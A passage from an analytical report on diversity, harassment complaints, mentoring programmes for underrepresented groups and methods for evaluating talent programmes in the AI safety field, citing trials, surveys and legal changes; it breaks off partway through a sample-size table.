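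For people of colour, the evidence points more towards recruitment than retention. White people's share of all respondents has fallen substantially since 2017. If people of colour had always joined at the same rate and left faster, the newest cohorts would still look more diverse, but white people's overall share would have stayed roughly constant. White respondents and others also expected to stay for about the same length of time. But a change in who answers the survey could explain the fall in white people's share.

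Following each cohort over time would give a much better answer. For example, Rethink Priorities could compare women's share of the people who joined in 2018 across the surveys of 2019, 2020, 2022 and 2024. A steady fall would suggest that women were leaving sooner than men. Some women might only have stopped answering surveys, but a short follow-up email could check this, because some respondents have agreed to have their answers linked across surveys.

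There is no comparable evidence for AI safety jobs. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* cites earlier research on AI teams reporting that workers from underrepresented groups were leaving the field. MATS knows where many of its former fellows work and could publish the share of men and the share of women among them who are still in AI safety after one, three and five years.

Even good retention figures would miss harm to people who stay in AI safety. Lucretia, a pseudonymous alignment researcher who spoke to TIME, writes that alleged abuse and the reaction to her reporting it held back her career. She later found what she calls a safe and welcoming research community in another city.

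### Complaints in a small field

CEA's community health team is the movement's main channel for complaints. It accepts anonymous reports through an online form, encourages people to report minor concerns, and can restrict people's access to events. According to one forum member, it has had the equivalent of five to seven full-time staff for years. The team has no authority over private parties or shared houses, where people in a small field may meet their future employers.

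In a 2022 post, a member of the team said she weighs the harm to the accused if a complaint is false against the harm to others if it is true. She prefers to impose restrictions privately, which protects the reputation of someone who may be innocent. But people who meet the accused elsewhere get no warning, and outsiders can't check whether the team treats well-connected people more leniently.

In 2023, a board member of Effective Ventures UK, the charity that then housed CEA, resigned after reports of sexual misconduct. A friend of his had handled earlier reports about him at CEA. Effective Ventures commissioned a law firm to investigate, and its boards concluded that the CEA team had handled some of the reports reasonably and others badly. They found no clear evidence that their friendship had unduly influenced the friend's response, but they criticised the lack of a formal way to pass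 such a case to someone else and of a clear rule about when to inform the boards.

Friendships like this are hard to avoid in a field this small. Suppose an investigator knows 200 of its 1,100 people well. If complaints involve people at random, the chance that she knows neither the accuser nor the accused is (900/1,100)², or about 67%. She would have a possible conflict of interest in about a third of cases. The proportion would be higher for complaints about prominent people, whom she is more likely to know.

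Informal ways of handling complaints can be worse than formal ones. TIME described a woman who mediated disputes over alleged sexual misconduct in the Bay Area and had been dating one of the accused men. She said she had spoken to both sides in that case but did not consider it an official mediation. Two women recalled her advising against going to the police in another dispute. She told TIME that involving the police could retraumatise people, that she believed the women, and that she had not handled everything perfectly.

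*Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (Robinson, 2024) describes reforms that Effective Ventures made after 2023, including revised policies on whistleblowing and harassment. A later case at CEA suggests that better policies are not enough. In November 2024 an employee sent several colleagues, including senior managers, a document of complaints about work. The document also described a sexual assault that another colleague had suffered outside work, and she had not consented to this disclosure. By her account, none of the managers acted on this for nine months, and she learned of the document only because one recipient told her privately. CEA's community health team tried to step in, but managers treated it as a human resources matter.

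She filed a formal complaint in 2025, and outside lawyers judged that the document amounted to harassment. CEA then proposed a no-contact order, although both employees worked in the same office of an organisation with about 50 staff. She resigned and appealed to the board. A second investigator found that the conduct was sexual harassment under British equality law and that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

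CEA's chief executive apologised publicly and acknowledged substantial mistakes. He said managers had focused on the employee's own complaints, which they had a duty to keep confidential, and had failed to recognise that the document itself was harmful. The employee who wrote it no longer works at CEA, which has since hired a new human resources manager. CEA's settlement with the woman had no confidentiality clause, so she could publish her account.

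Several small organisations could share the cost of an independent investigator not directly employed by any of them. The investigator could take any complaint about a senior person or about someone the usual complaint handler knows, and report to the board. This would cost more than an internal process and might be slower, but it would let complainants approach someone who has no influence over their next job.

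### Codes of conduct and accessibility

A code of conduct is most useful where people disagree about what is acceptable. The woman who had encountered unwanted flirting at conferences praised CEA's community health team for clarifying the rules, including those on private messages in the conference app. Other organisations could similarly set rules that apply without proof of bad intentions. A grantmaker could require staff to withdraw from decisions about friends, partners and former partners, and a fellowship could bar interviewers from hosting candidates in their homes.

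People in this field often live and socialise with colleagues. If the few dozen people who distribute money for AI safety had to withdraw from decisions about everyone they knew, there might be nobody left to judge some applications. Disclosure may be enough for an ordinary acquaintance, but a sexual relationship or close friendship with an applicant should rule a grantmaker out.

CSER's working group on wellbeing and inclusion wrote guidelines for inclusive events and a statement on workplace adjustments for the staff handbook. CSER also organised mental health first aid training for many staff. It has not published evidence of what these measures achieved. A written statement may help disabled staff who are unsure whether they can ask for adjustments, but it won't reassure those who expect that asking will damage their careers.

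Employers can reduce that risk by asking all new staff what they need, so that nobody has to disclose a disability to start the conversation. They can also make some adjustments standard. For example, sending slides before every event helps blind participants, people who read English slowly and anyone sitting at the back. Disabled researchers need to be able to read the papers and take part in the meetings to make the contribution that Wells-Jensen and Beard expect of them.

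### Training

Organisations often respond to complaints with training, as CEA did after the second investigation. The best trial of diversity training is *The mixed effects of online diversity training* (Chang, Milkman and colleagues, 2019). The researchers randomly assigned 3,016 employees of a global organisation to a short online course about bias or a placebo course, and tracked their attitudes and workplace decisions for up to 20 weeks. The course improved attitudes but did not change behaviour among groups that had been less supportive of women, while it changed some behaviour among groups that already strongly supported women.

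Training managers to deal with harassment may work better. In *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs* (2019), Dobbin and Kalev studied 805 American companies over 32 years. They used the number of women in management as an indirect measure of success, because women often quit after being harassed. The number tended to rise after companies trained managers to notice problems and intervene, but to fall after they trained all employees on forbidden behaviour or introduced formal grievance procedures. Such procedures can provoke retaliation without satisfying the people who complain.

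Companies chose these measures themselves, so other changes may explain part of the pattern. Most AI safety organisations are also far smaller than these companies. But the findings fit what happened at CEA, where several managers read the document and none intervened. CEA's chief executive wrote that it would be naive to expect traditional training to solve every problem. A course for managers would be more useful if they practised on realistic cases, such as a confidential complaint that itself contains harassment.

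## Mentoring and programmes reserved for underrepresented groups

Mentoring is meant to give newcomers the help that people with friends in the field get informally. Much of this is the kind of information the experienced career changers lacked, such as which programmes exist and what an employer means by an unfamiliar job title. Mentors can also introduce newcomers to colleagues, which matters most to those who live far from Berkeley or London. A mentor's reference helps with a harder barrier, which is that employers prefer candidates whom a trusted colleague has worked with. Encouragement may help people who would otherwise rule themselves out.

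These kinds of help take very different amounts of time. A mentor can explain in a single call how fellowships choose people, but can't honestly recommend a researcher without watching them do research. Pairs who talk about careers once a month can exchange advice and contacts, but the mentor will rarely be able to write a reference that an employer trusts.

Women may also find it harder to get a mentor without a formal programme. A woman with five years' full-time experience in AI safety described her search for mentors in a comment on the launch announcement by Athena (2023), a mentoring programme for women in AI alignment. She wrote that for a while it felt as if every senior researcher she approached tried to date her and then avoided her when she refused, which seriously affected her career. This is one person's account, but a programme that assigns mentors and handles complaints could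 reduce the risk.

### Magnify Mentoring

Magnify Mentoring began in 2019 as WANBAM, a network for women, non-binary people and trans people of any gender who were interested in effective altruism. WANBAM based its case on the 2019 EA Survey, in which personal contact was the most important factor in keeping people in the movement. Women were also twice as likely as men to name a lack of diversity or welcomingness as a barrier.

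Eligibility has varied between rounds. The July 2025 round was open to people of all genders from underrepresented groups, especially those from poorer countries, low-income households and underrepresented ethnic groups. A later round, advertised on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board with a March 2026 deadline, was only for women, non-binary and trans people.

In its early rounds, the organisation sent each promising application to a suitable mentor. If the mentor agreed, the pair had a trial meeting, and both then reported whether the match suited them. *KMF's Quick takes* (KMF, 2023) reports that matching usually takes four to six weeks. Pairs now meet for 60 to 90 minutes a month over six months, or six to nine hours in total. At first, some pairs didn't know what to discuss and stopped meeting, so the organisers wrote an optional guide for six conversations.

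WANBAM mentored more than 300 people in its first two years, about 40% of them people of colour. It had raised $182,000 by then, or about $600 per mentee, excluding the volunteer mentors' time. The planned cost of one fellow in Cape Town would have paid for about 34 mentees. At that cost per mentee, the programme needs to change only a few careers to be worthwhile.

According to the latest totals in *Magnify Mentoring* (KMF, 2025), 210 mentors worked with 203 mentees from 51 countries in 2024–25. Mentees who answered a survey reported 24 changes of career plan and 10 "accelerations", presumably faster progress on an existing plan. KMF gives no response rate. If every mentee answered, at most 12% changed their plans, but if only a third answered, up to 35% of respondents could have done so. The summary also doesn't explain what counts as a change or how many of the new plans involved AI safety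 or GCR. Magnify serves the whole of effective altruism, including people who want to work on animal welfare or global poverty.

Mentees like the programme. Their willingness to recommend it averaged 8.87 out of 10 over all rounds and 9.13 in the latest. In an early round where mentees rated both the programme and their own match, they gave the programme 9.3 and the match 8.6, so some of the programme's appeal probably came from the wider community. People whose pairing had broken down may also have been less likely to fill in the form, so these averages may be too high.

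WANBAM's individual stories show more about how mentoring helps. One mentee applied for a policy fellowship at a mentor's suggestion and got in. Someone hired by a large effective altruist organisation said WANBAM had played a "major role" in the decision to apply. Information and encouragement could plausibly have had these effects, but WANBAM chose which stories to publish, and some of these people might have succeeded without a mentor. Open Philanthropy's *Magnify Mentoring General Support* records a grant of $320,000 over two years, which would have been enough for a better follow-up.

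### Athena

Athena gives women research practice and career advice. Claire Short, a former MATS fellow, designed it after interviewing women in alignment and effective altruism. She wanted to support qualified women who might otherwise leave. Her announcement lists bias, family obligations, unwanted romantic approaches from colleagues, isolation and a lack of other women as possible hurdles. She has not said how many women she interviewed or how common each hurdle was.

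Athena's first programme, in early 2024, combined a week in Oxford with two months of remote mentoring. Women and people of other marginalised genders could apply if they had some research or technical experience. Fellows met their mentors for an hour a week, about the same total time as Magnify provides. But an Athena mentor spends that time on a research project and can later describe the fellow's work to an employer.

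Short recruited 12 mentors and 13 fellows, plus two people who came only for the retreat. Some participants later joined MATS and similar programmes. When she sought funding for a second round, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, asked whether those participants would have got in without her programme. She replied that she had not asked them directly.

The closest question on Athena's survey was whether the programme would offer advantages that participants couldn't find elsewhere. Ten said yes, one said "to some extent", and one said other fellowships were good too. Nearly everyone in the group of about 13 answered, but the question was about what they expected rather than what happened to them.

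About 8% of women who applied to recent MATS rounds and stated their gender met the mentors' standard. At that rate, about one of the 13 Athena fellows would have succeeded if all had applied. They were probably stronger than the average applicant because they had already passed an interview, so even three or four successes would not show that the programme caused them. Athena continued after its first round, and the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *AI Alignment Mentorship Program for Women (Fall 2025)* (2025) advertised a ten-week remote version with a retreat.

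### The dispute over Athena's evidence

Short's announcement cited research to show that diverse teams are more innovative and that women benefit from all-female programmes. A commenter, Larks, checked the four sources behind these and related claims. Larks's full criticism is in the comments on *Announcing Athena*.

One source was a magazine article about male scientists who had overlooked women's needs, for example in research on drugs and seat belts. Larks doubted that this was relevant to subjects such as interpretability. The second was a study of seven women who did a software project together. The third was a study of 74 participants in a programme for women in science, most of whom said they liked it and that it made them more likely to pursue science. Neither study had random assignment or a control group, and the researcher took part in both. The fourth source was a web page that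 quoted Oxfam without linking to any research.

Larks was right that these sources are too weak to support Short's claims. Short replied that she regretted emphasizing them so much and had meant them as additional insights, not proof. Her main reasons came from her interviews, and she pointed out that a lack of good studies doesn't mean women have no problems in the field.

Several other commenters supported Athena because they thought AI safety needs every capable researcher it can get and so shouldn't put women off. This argument holds even if women don't have different ideas from men, but only if the programme attracts or keeps women whom the field would otherwise lose. Athena's results don't yet show that it does.

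The commenters then argued about whether women are excluded at all. One cited a large review of academic science as evidence that hiring in male-dominated subjects favours women. Another replied that the review found equal treatment in three of the six areas it examined, an advantage for women in one and an advantage for men in two. MATS selected men and women at almost the same rate, which gives some support to the first commenter. But selection can be fair even if women face the problems Short described, such as isolation and unwanted advances, because these mostly affect women before they apply or after they join.

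### Open advising at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) offers advice to anyone interested in global catastrophic risk who sends a short email. GCRI encourages people from underrepresented groups to apply but doesn't reserve places for them.

| Year | People who got in touch | People GCRI spoke to | Introductions made |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 96 | 81 | 44 |
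| 2023 | 50 | 43 | 54 |
| 2024 | not stated | 23 | 16 |

According to GCRI's *Summary of the 2021 Advising and Collaboration Program* (2021), eight of that year's participants worked closely enough with the institute to become GCRI fellows, or about one in ten of the people it spoke to. That is a high rate for a programme that consists mostly of single conversations. Four participants presented research with GCRI at a risk analysis conference that none of the four had attended before. This kind of help can lead to references, because the adviser sees how participants work.

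In 2023, about half of those who responded to the programme's open call lived outside the United States and Britain, in countries including Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Vietnam (GCRI, 2023). The published summaries don't give participants' gender or race. The programme depends heavily on very few advisers. GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) says the core team had shrunk from five people to one, the executive director Seth Baum.

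### Black in AI Safety and Ethics

The most ambitious reserved programme now running is the Black in AI Safety and Ethics (BASE) fellowship, which started in late 2025. Within about two months, BASE had over 250 people in its online community, more than 400 expressions of interest in the fellowship and over 50 applications from mentors. This suggests that the small number of Black researchers in AI safety isn't simply due to a lack of interest.

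The part-time fellowship lasts 12 weeks. The original plan was four weeks of training followed by eight weeks of research with a mentor. The autumn 2026 cohort started on 8 September, with mentoring from 19 October to 18 December, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board (2026).

BASE argues that existing safety teams have similar backgrounds and may therefore make the same mistakes when they assess threats. This is the accuracy argument for diversity. However, much of BASE's training uses the same courses as the rest of the field, which could reduce any gain in accuracy. Its research plans are more distinctive, since they include looking for failures on kinds of data that current evaluations neglect.

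BASE set numerical targets before its first cohort, which few programmes in the field do. It wanted at least 80% of fellows to finish, 70% to complete a project and publish something, and 60% to move on to a next step. A next step could be a job or another fellowship, and BASE should report the two separately because training places already outnumber jobs. It doesn't seem to have published results against these targets yet.

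Money has been the main constraint. BASE asked for about $351,000 for its first six months, including a $4,800 stipend for each fellow. According to BASE's *Creating a Stronger Pipeline into Technical AI Safety Research*, it raised about $15,000 in 12 months. It still trained 20 fellows in its first cohort, and now also teaches an online technical course to 20 people. For February 2027, it plans a 16-week version with in-person weekend sessions and $275 of computing per participant, far less than MATS provides.

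### A hackathon for women

Short events require much less of participants. More than 350 people around the world took part in the Women in AI Safety Hackathon over a long weekend in March 2025. The event was open to men too and required no experience. Participants could work on interpretability, public education or social science. 42AI's *Women in AI Safety Hackathon* (2025) lists a $600 prize for each subject and $400 in computing credits for participants.

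Five teams at the Paris site submitted projects on subjects such as bias in CV screening and safeguards for medical chatbots. Most of those participants were attempting a research paper for the first time, according to 42AI's *Hackathon Women in AI Safety*. A weekend gives participants enough time to find out whether they enjoy the work, but not to build a relationship with a mentor. Nobody seems to have published how many participants went on to a course or fellowship.

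Epoch AI (2023) announced a joint mentoring programme with the Forecasting Research Institute, reserved for women, non-binary and trans people who wanted to work on AI forecasting. It had six mentors.

### A randomised trial among economists

The strongest evidence that mentoring can help women in a male-dominated research field comes from economics. From 2004 to 2014, the American Economic Association held a two-day workshop called CeMENT every other year for women in junior academic posts at research universities. It had more applicants than places, so the organisers grouped eligible women by research area and chose participants by lottery within each group.

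Before the workshop, each participant circulated a paper or grant proposal. Groups of four or five women then met with one or two senior female economists and spent about an hour on each participant's work. Panels of mentors also covered publishing, grants, teaching and how universities decide on tenure (a permanent academic post).

*Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors?* (Blau, Currie and colleagues, 2010) reported early results from a mentoring programme. Five years after the first workshop, participants had on average 0.4 more federal grants and three more publications than the control group, and were 25 percentage points more likely to have a paper in a top journal.

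Ginther, Currie and colleagues (2020), in *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?*, followed all six cohorts until 2018. Their sample had 365 women, 202 of whom had won a place and 163 of whom had not. But 28 of those 163 later reapplied and attended a workshop, so a simple comparison of the two groups would understate the effect. The researchers corrected for this with a method that, in its simplest form, is:

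effect of attending = difference in outcomes between the groups ÷ difference in the share who attended

If everyone who won a place attended, the second difference is 1 − 28/163, or about 0.83. A gap of nine percentage points between the groups would then mean attending had an effect of about 11 points. The table gives the corrected estimates, with approximate confidence intervals calculated from the standard errors.

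| Outcome in 2018 | Share of all 365 women | Effect of attending, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tenured or tenure-track job | 74.0% | +11.0 | 0 to 22 |
| Such a job at a top-100 institution | 28.2% | +15.9 | 5 to 27 |
| Tenure anywhere | 55.1% | −5.3 | −17 to 6 |
| Tenure at a top-50 institution | 12.6% | +9.3 | 1 to 17 |
| Tenure at an unranked institution | 18.6% | −12.0 | −22 to −2 |
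| Job outside academia | 23.3% | −9.5 | −20 to 1 |

The workshops seem to have kept women in academia and moved them to more prestigious institutions, but there is no sign that they increased the number with tenure. More participants were still on the tenure track in 2018, so the tenure result might differ in a later follow-up.

The estimates are also imprecise. Several intervals reach or come close to zero, and the researchers tested many outcomes. Only about 46 of the 365 women had tenure at a top-50 institution. The later effects on research output were smaller than the early ones, at 1.6 more publications and 0.15 more grants before tenure, though the two aren't measured in quite the same way. Ginther and colleagues describe the effect on grants as significant, but given their standard error, it falls short of the usual thresholds for significance.

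When the researchers accounted for publications and grants, the effect on tenure at a top-50 institution fell from 9.3 to 6.2 points. Participants may therefore have benefited from contacts and advice as well as from publishing more. Many stayed in touch with people from the workshop for years, which makes it more plausible that a two-day workshop had a lasting effect.

### Female and male mentors in engineering

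CeMENT's mentors were all women, so the trial can't show whether the mentor's gender matters. Dennehy and Dasgupta (2017) tested this in *Female Peer Mentors Early in College Increase Women's Positive Academic Experiences and Retention in Engineering*. They randomly assigned 150 women starting engineering degrees to a female mentor, a male mentor or no mentor for their first year. The mentors were older engineering students.

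At the end of the year, all the women with female mentors were still studying engineering, compared with 82% of those with male mentors and 89% of those without a mentor. Women with female mentors also kept more of their confidence and sense of belonging, which, unlike grades, predicted who stayed.

Each group had only about 50 women, so the difference between having a female mentor and having no mentor is five or six people. The trial does not show that male mentors do harm, but it suggests that for women at the start of a course, feeling that they belong may matter more than technical help.

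AI safety would struggle to give every woman a female mentor. If women still make up about a tenth of the roughly 600 people in technical work, there are about 60 of them. At least 430 women applied to MATS for the summer of 2026 alone, or about seven for each potential mentor. Mentoring them all would take up much of senior women's research time and hurt their own careers. Magnify partly avoids this problem by recruiting mentors from many professions, but some of them, such as civil servants, can't supervise interpretability projects.

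### Whether the effects would carry over

Mentoring could have a larger effect in AI safety than in economics because AI safety employers rely more on personal recommendations and outsiders have few written rules to follow. A female economist who missed the workshop still had a doctorate, usually a former supervisor, and colleagues who had been through the tenure process, whereas someone who learns about AI safety from a website may know nobody who works in it.

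Magnify may also have a smaller effect than CeMENT, whose participants already had research posts and needed help with one well-understood hurdle. Magnify's mentees range from recent graduates to leaders and have very different goals. The number of jobs also limits what mentoring can achieve. If 100 people compete for ten posts, better advice for 20 of them changes who gets the posts but doesn't create any more. This could still make the field more diverse, and it could improve research if the advice helps employers find better people. CeMENT faced the same limit, because top departments also have few permanent posts, and the trial did not measure who missed out.

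The CeMENT result is most relevant to women who have finished a fellowship or are in their first job in AI safety. A two-day workshop where senior researchers read participants' work would follow CeMENT closely and cost little. Athena's Oxford retreat is the most similar existing programme, but most of its participants are at an earlier career stage.

### Objections to reserved places

Some people think it is unfair to exclude anyone from a scarce opportunity because of sex or race, whatever the average differences between groups. A man who grew up poor and knows nobody in the field may need a mentor more than a woman from a famous university does. One critic of Athena called such programmes "demographic favouritism" and said that most people who agreed with him stayed silent for fear of being called bigots.

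Supporters can reply that the exclusion is limited, because a man who can't join Athena can still apply to MATS and most other fellowships, and Athena doesn't decide who gets a job. This reply is good for a small mentoring programme but weaker if an employer reserves a paid post. It also doesn't help the poor man without contacts, whereas Magnify's July 2025 round would have, because it treated poverty as a reason for admission.

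Reserved programmes may also stigmatise their participants. An employer might assume that someone from a reserved programme couldn't get into an open one, and participants might suspect the same of themselves. The risk is greatest when selection is lax and employers know only the programme's name, and much smaller when a respected researcher can describe what the participant did. No one seems to have tested how AI safety employers react to these programmes on a CV.

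Reserved programmes might also separate people from the networks they need to join. A group of only newcomers can offer support but few introductions to employers. CeMENT avoided this by pairing junior women with successful senior ones, and WANBAM recruited mentors from most of the prominent effective altruist organisations. Programme directors could check for this problem by counting how many participants later work with someone they met through a mentor.

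The debate itself can put people off. One woman wrote that the long criticisms of Athena made her less willing to start a project in AI safety, and she later deactivated her account. Critics answered that weak evidence deserves the same scrutiny here as anywhere else. They were right about the standard, but Short was proposing a pilot for about a dozen people, and organisers often start pilots on little evidence in order to gather more.

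### American law and funding since January 2025

American courts had begun to restrict race-based programmes before President Trump returned to office. Section 1981, a civil rights law from 1866, forbids racial discrimination in private contracts, even by organisations that receive no public money. In June 2024 a federal appeals court in Atlanta relied on it to block the Fearless Fund, a venture capital firm, from running a grant contest open only to businesses owned by Black women. The firm later closed the contest to settle the case. A fellowship that pays only Black researchers to do agreed work would face a similar legal risk in the United States. An unpaid reading group with the same restriction would face less risk, because it may not involve a contract.

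Section 1981 doesn't cover sex, so it doesn't prohibit programmes for women. But employers must also comply with Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race and sex. In March 2025 the agency that enforces Title VII warned that it applies to mentoring, training and fellowships as well as hiring. An AI company that reserved a fellowship for women would therefore take a much bigger legal risk than a charity that arranges volunteer mentors for women. State laws against discrimination may apply to both.

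Trump's executive order of 21 January 2025 did not change these laws, but it requires federal contractors and grant recipients to certify that they run no diversity programmes that break anti-discrimination law. A false certification can lead to heavy damages. In July 2025 the Justice Department told recipients of federal funds that internships and mentoring programmes reserved for one racial group are unlawful, even if their purpose is to promote diversity.

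Magnify, Athena and BASE rely mainly on private donors, so these funding rules affect them less than they affect universities. But a university with federal grants may now refuse to host a reserved fellowship or lend it a room. Evidence will also be harder to get. The National Science Foundation, which paid for both the CeMENT workshops and their evaluation, announced in April 2025 that its efforts to broaden participation must be open to all Americans, and it cancelled many existing grants.

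British law is more permissive. The Equality Act 2010 allows proportionate measures to help disadvantaged or underrepresented groups, which could cover a women's retreat in Oxford. American organisers who want to limit their legal risk can advertise to women but admit everyone, as the hackathon did. They could also recruit many female mentors and let participants choose whom to work with, which might preserve much of the benefit that Dennehy and Dasgupta found.

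## How to tell whether a programme caused its results

None of the 17 well-known AI safety training programmes reviewed in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) has published results for a comparison group. The programmes include MATS, SPAR, BlueDot Impact and AI Safety Camp. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to the field, based the review on what each programme makes public.

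| What the programme publishes | Programmes out of 17 |
| --- | --- |
| A comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its results | 2 |
| Caveats beside its main figure | 2 |

When these programmes discuss their counterfactual effect (the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them), they rely on participants' opinions.

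BlueDot Impact states on its website that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months" of a course, but it doesn't define an impactful role or say how many graduates the percentage is based on. BlueDot also reports more than 10,000 alumni. A quarter of them would be more than 2,500 people, over twice McAleese's total for the whole field, so either the rate covers only some alumni or BlueDot is again counting a broad range of jobs.

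Thomas-Walters looked only at what programmes publish. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without sharing the results. Coefficient Giving, the main funder, may therefore know more than the public does, but other donors and applicants can't check its conclusions.

### How a useless programme can have a high success rate

Suppose a fellowship has 1,000 applicants. The 100 strongest each have a 75% chance of working in AI safety two years later, whether or not they get in, and the other 900 each have a 10% chance. If the fellowship admits the 100 strongest, it can truthfully report that about 75% of its alumni work in AI safety, compared with about 10% of the people it rejected, even though it didn't change anyone's chances.

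This is selection bias, because the two groups already differed before the programme began. Another fellowship might admit 100 outsiders who each have a 10% chance and raise that chance to 30%.

| | Strong applicants, useless fellowship | Outsiders, useful fellowship |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would have entered the field anyway | 75 | 10 |
| Entered the field | 75 | 30 |
| Reported success rate | 75% | 30% |
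| People the fellowship added | 0 | 20 |

A funder who compares only success rates may choose a fellowship that made no difference over one that did. Programmes for people with few contacts in the field are especially likely to be passed over, because fewer of their participants would have succeeded without help. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* similarly argues that when fellowships admit people who are less committed to the field, fewer of them may stay in it, but the fellowship has more room to change what they do.

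There is some evidence of selection bias at MATS. About 30% of alumni in a 2024 survey said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters argues that people this motivated would probably have entered the field anyway, though some may just have had savings. According to MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, fellows' publication records when they applied helped predict whether they published afterwards. Some of the papers MATS alumni write therefore probably reflect skills they had before the programme.

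### Alumni surveys

An alumni survey is the cheapest and weakest kind of evaluation. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) responded. Of these, 78% said they were working on alignment, but that figure combines the 49% who had a job or internship with the 29% who were doing independent research.

A 46% response rate implies that about 85 alumni did not answer. If none of them worked on alignment, the true share would be 36%, and if all of them did, it would be 90%. Only one of the 72 respondents worked on AI capabilities, meaning making AI more powerful. MATS later disclosed two more alumni in such work, who had answered too late to be included in the statistics. People who respond late or never may well have different careers from those who respond promptly, though two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

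MATS also asked about its own influence, and 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. "Possibly" is a much weaker claim than "probably", so the combined figure is hard to interpret. Respondents had to guess what they would have done otherwise, including whether another fellowship would have accepted them.

When a later MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, asked its 123 respondents how MATS had helped, 32 mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS concludes that connections and credentials matter more than skills. The three answers about connections and credentials together outnumber skills by more than two to one, though skills were the most common single answer. The field gains if MATS makes people better researchers, but if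 it mainly improves their CVs, it may just help them get jobs ahead of equally good candidates.

The 2025 survey's employment figures are less useful. For one cohort, 94% of respondents are listed under AI safety organisations and 100% under leading AI companies, so the categories must overlap. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond and treats the results as an upper bound.

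Organisers can prevent missing survey responses, at least at the end of a course. The *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* describes an anonymous survey that had a 100% response rate because the organisers paid stipends only to graduates who confirmed that they had completed it. But even if every participant responds, the survey still has no comparison group. Taborda Burgos, Bouchot and Hansen (2026), in *The Impact Sector is Confusing Satisfaction with Impact*, criticise charities and investors for relying on participants' ratings, though they accept that these surveys are cheap and give people a voice.

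An outside evaluator can use the same kind of data more cautiously. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* combined a survey with tracking of participants' careers, and estimated that 5–10% of participants plausibly became AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. This put the cost at roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per researcher. If the camp changed no careers among people who didn't respond to the survey, the rate would be only 1.6% (4 of 249), and the cost per researcher would be at least three times as high. AI Safety Camp published the assessment in full, including the lower estimate.

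### Applicants who just missed a place

People who nearly got into a programme make a much better comparison group than everyone it rejected. In a regression discontinuity design, researchers look for a sudden jump in outcomes at the score an applicant needed for a place. In its simplest form, they fit:

outcome = a + b × (score − cutoff) + e × accepted

"Accepted" is 1 for people who got in and 0 for everyone else. The number b is how much outcomes improve with each extra mark, and e is the effect of the programme.

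Suppose the cutoff for admission to a fellowship is a score of 70. Eighteen months later, 45% of fellows who scored 71 work in the field, compared with 35% of rejected applicants who scored 69. If the rate otherwise rises by one percentage point per mark, the two-mark difference in scores explains two points of the ten-point gap, and the programme explains the other eight.

The design works best when small differences in score mean little, as seems true here. Thomas-Walters cites a case in which a senior researcher reassessed 60 junior AI safety researchers. Their average rating hardly changed, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 on a ten-point scale. If those changes are independent and follow a bell curve, someone first rated half a point below another person has about a 40% chance of ending up ahead.

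Programmes could run such a study now on past applicants, using LinkedIn and conference proceedings to find out who works in AI safety and who has published. BlueDot Impact did part of this for its 2022 course. According to its *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact*, it received 450 applications, made 342 offers, and judged that 18 of the 342 people (5%) already worked on AI safety. It later looked up what those 342 were doing. Looking up the other 108 applicants too would have given some idea of how many people entered the field without the course.

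Applicants who narrowly miss a place at one fellowship often get into another, so a near-miss study would show how much better the first fellowship is than the alternatives. Applicants choosing between fellowships need that comparison, but it would understate what fellowships achieve as a whole. The study also measures the effect only on people near the cutoff. A staff member at ML4Good, which runs short AI safety courses, objected that the best three participants in a class of 15 often matter more than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Nobody has tested this, so a near-miss study would be better evidence on whether to add places than on whether to close a programme.

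Using old applications also raises a privacy issue, because people submitted them for a different purpose. Thomas-Walters suggests asking for fresh consent or documenting a legal justification, and not reporting individual results. Programmes could also analyse the data privately and publish the results only if they are flattering. To prevent this, they could register in advance which outcomes they will measure and how they will analyse them, and have people's jobs classified by someone who doesn't know who took part.

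### A lottery among near-equal applicants

Choosing among suitable applicants by lottery, as in the trial of mentoring for female economists, gives the strongest evidence.

A programme can guarantee places to its best applicants and hold a lottery only among other strong ones. In the summer of 2026, MATS's mentors ranked 189 people for 126 offers. MATS could have made 63 offers to the highest-ranked and drawn lots for the other 63 among the remaining 126 people. With a separate draw for each mentor, every fellow would still have been someone their mentor wanted.

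Some fellowships could hold a lottery without taking a place from anyone who met their usual standard. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. They could fill the spare places by drawing lots among applicants just below that standard.

Members of the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about whether a lottery would be fair. One said it would be harsh to lose an important opportunity by chance after coming top. Another thought it would be fair if organisers explained the rules in advance and the ranking was mostly noise, and suggested giving applicants who lost a certificate showing that they had qualified. The certificate would change what the trial measured, since part of a fellowship's value is showing employers that someone was good enough to get in.

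Charities have used lotteries to allocate bigger opportunities. Malengo, which helps Ugandan students move to Germany, has published early results from a randomised trial. Students in the programme reported less discrimination and harassment than the control group, mainly because women experienced much less sexual harassment. Malengo's own survey had an 89% response rate, but without the control group it could not have shown that moving caused the difference.

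### How many people a study needs

Evaluators usually want a study with 80% power at the 5% level. It then has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, and only a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none. To detect a change in a success rate from p₁ to p₂, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

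Here 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people.

| Share in the field without the programme | Share with it | People needed in each group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 45% | about 1,530 |
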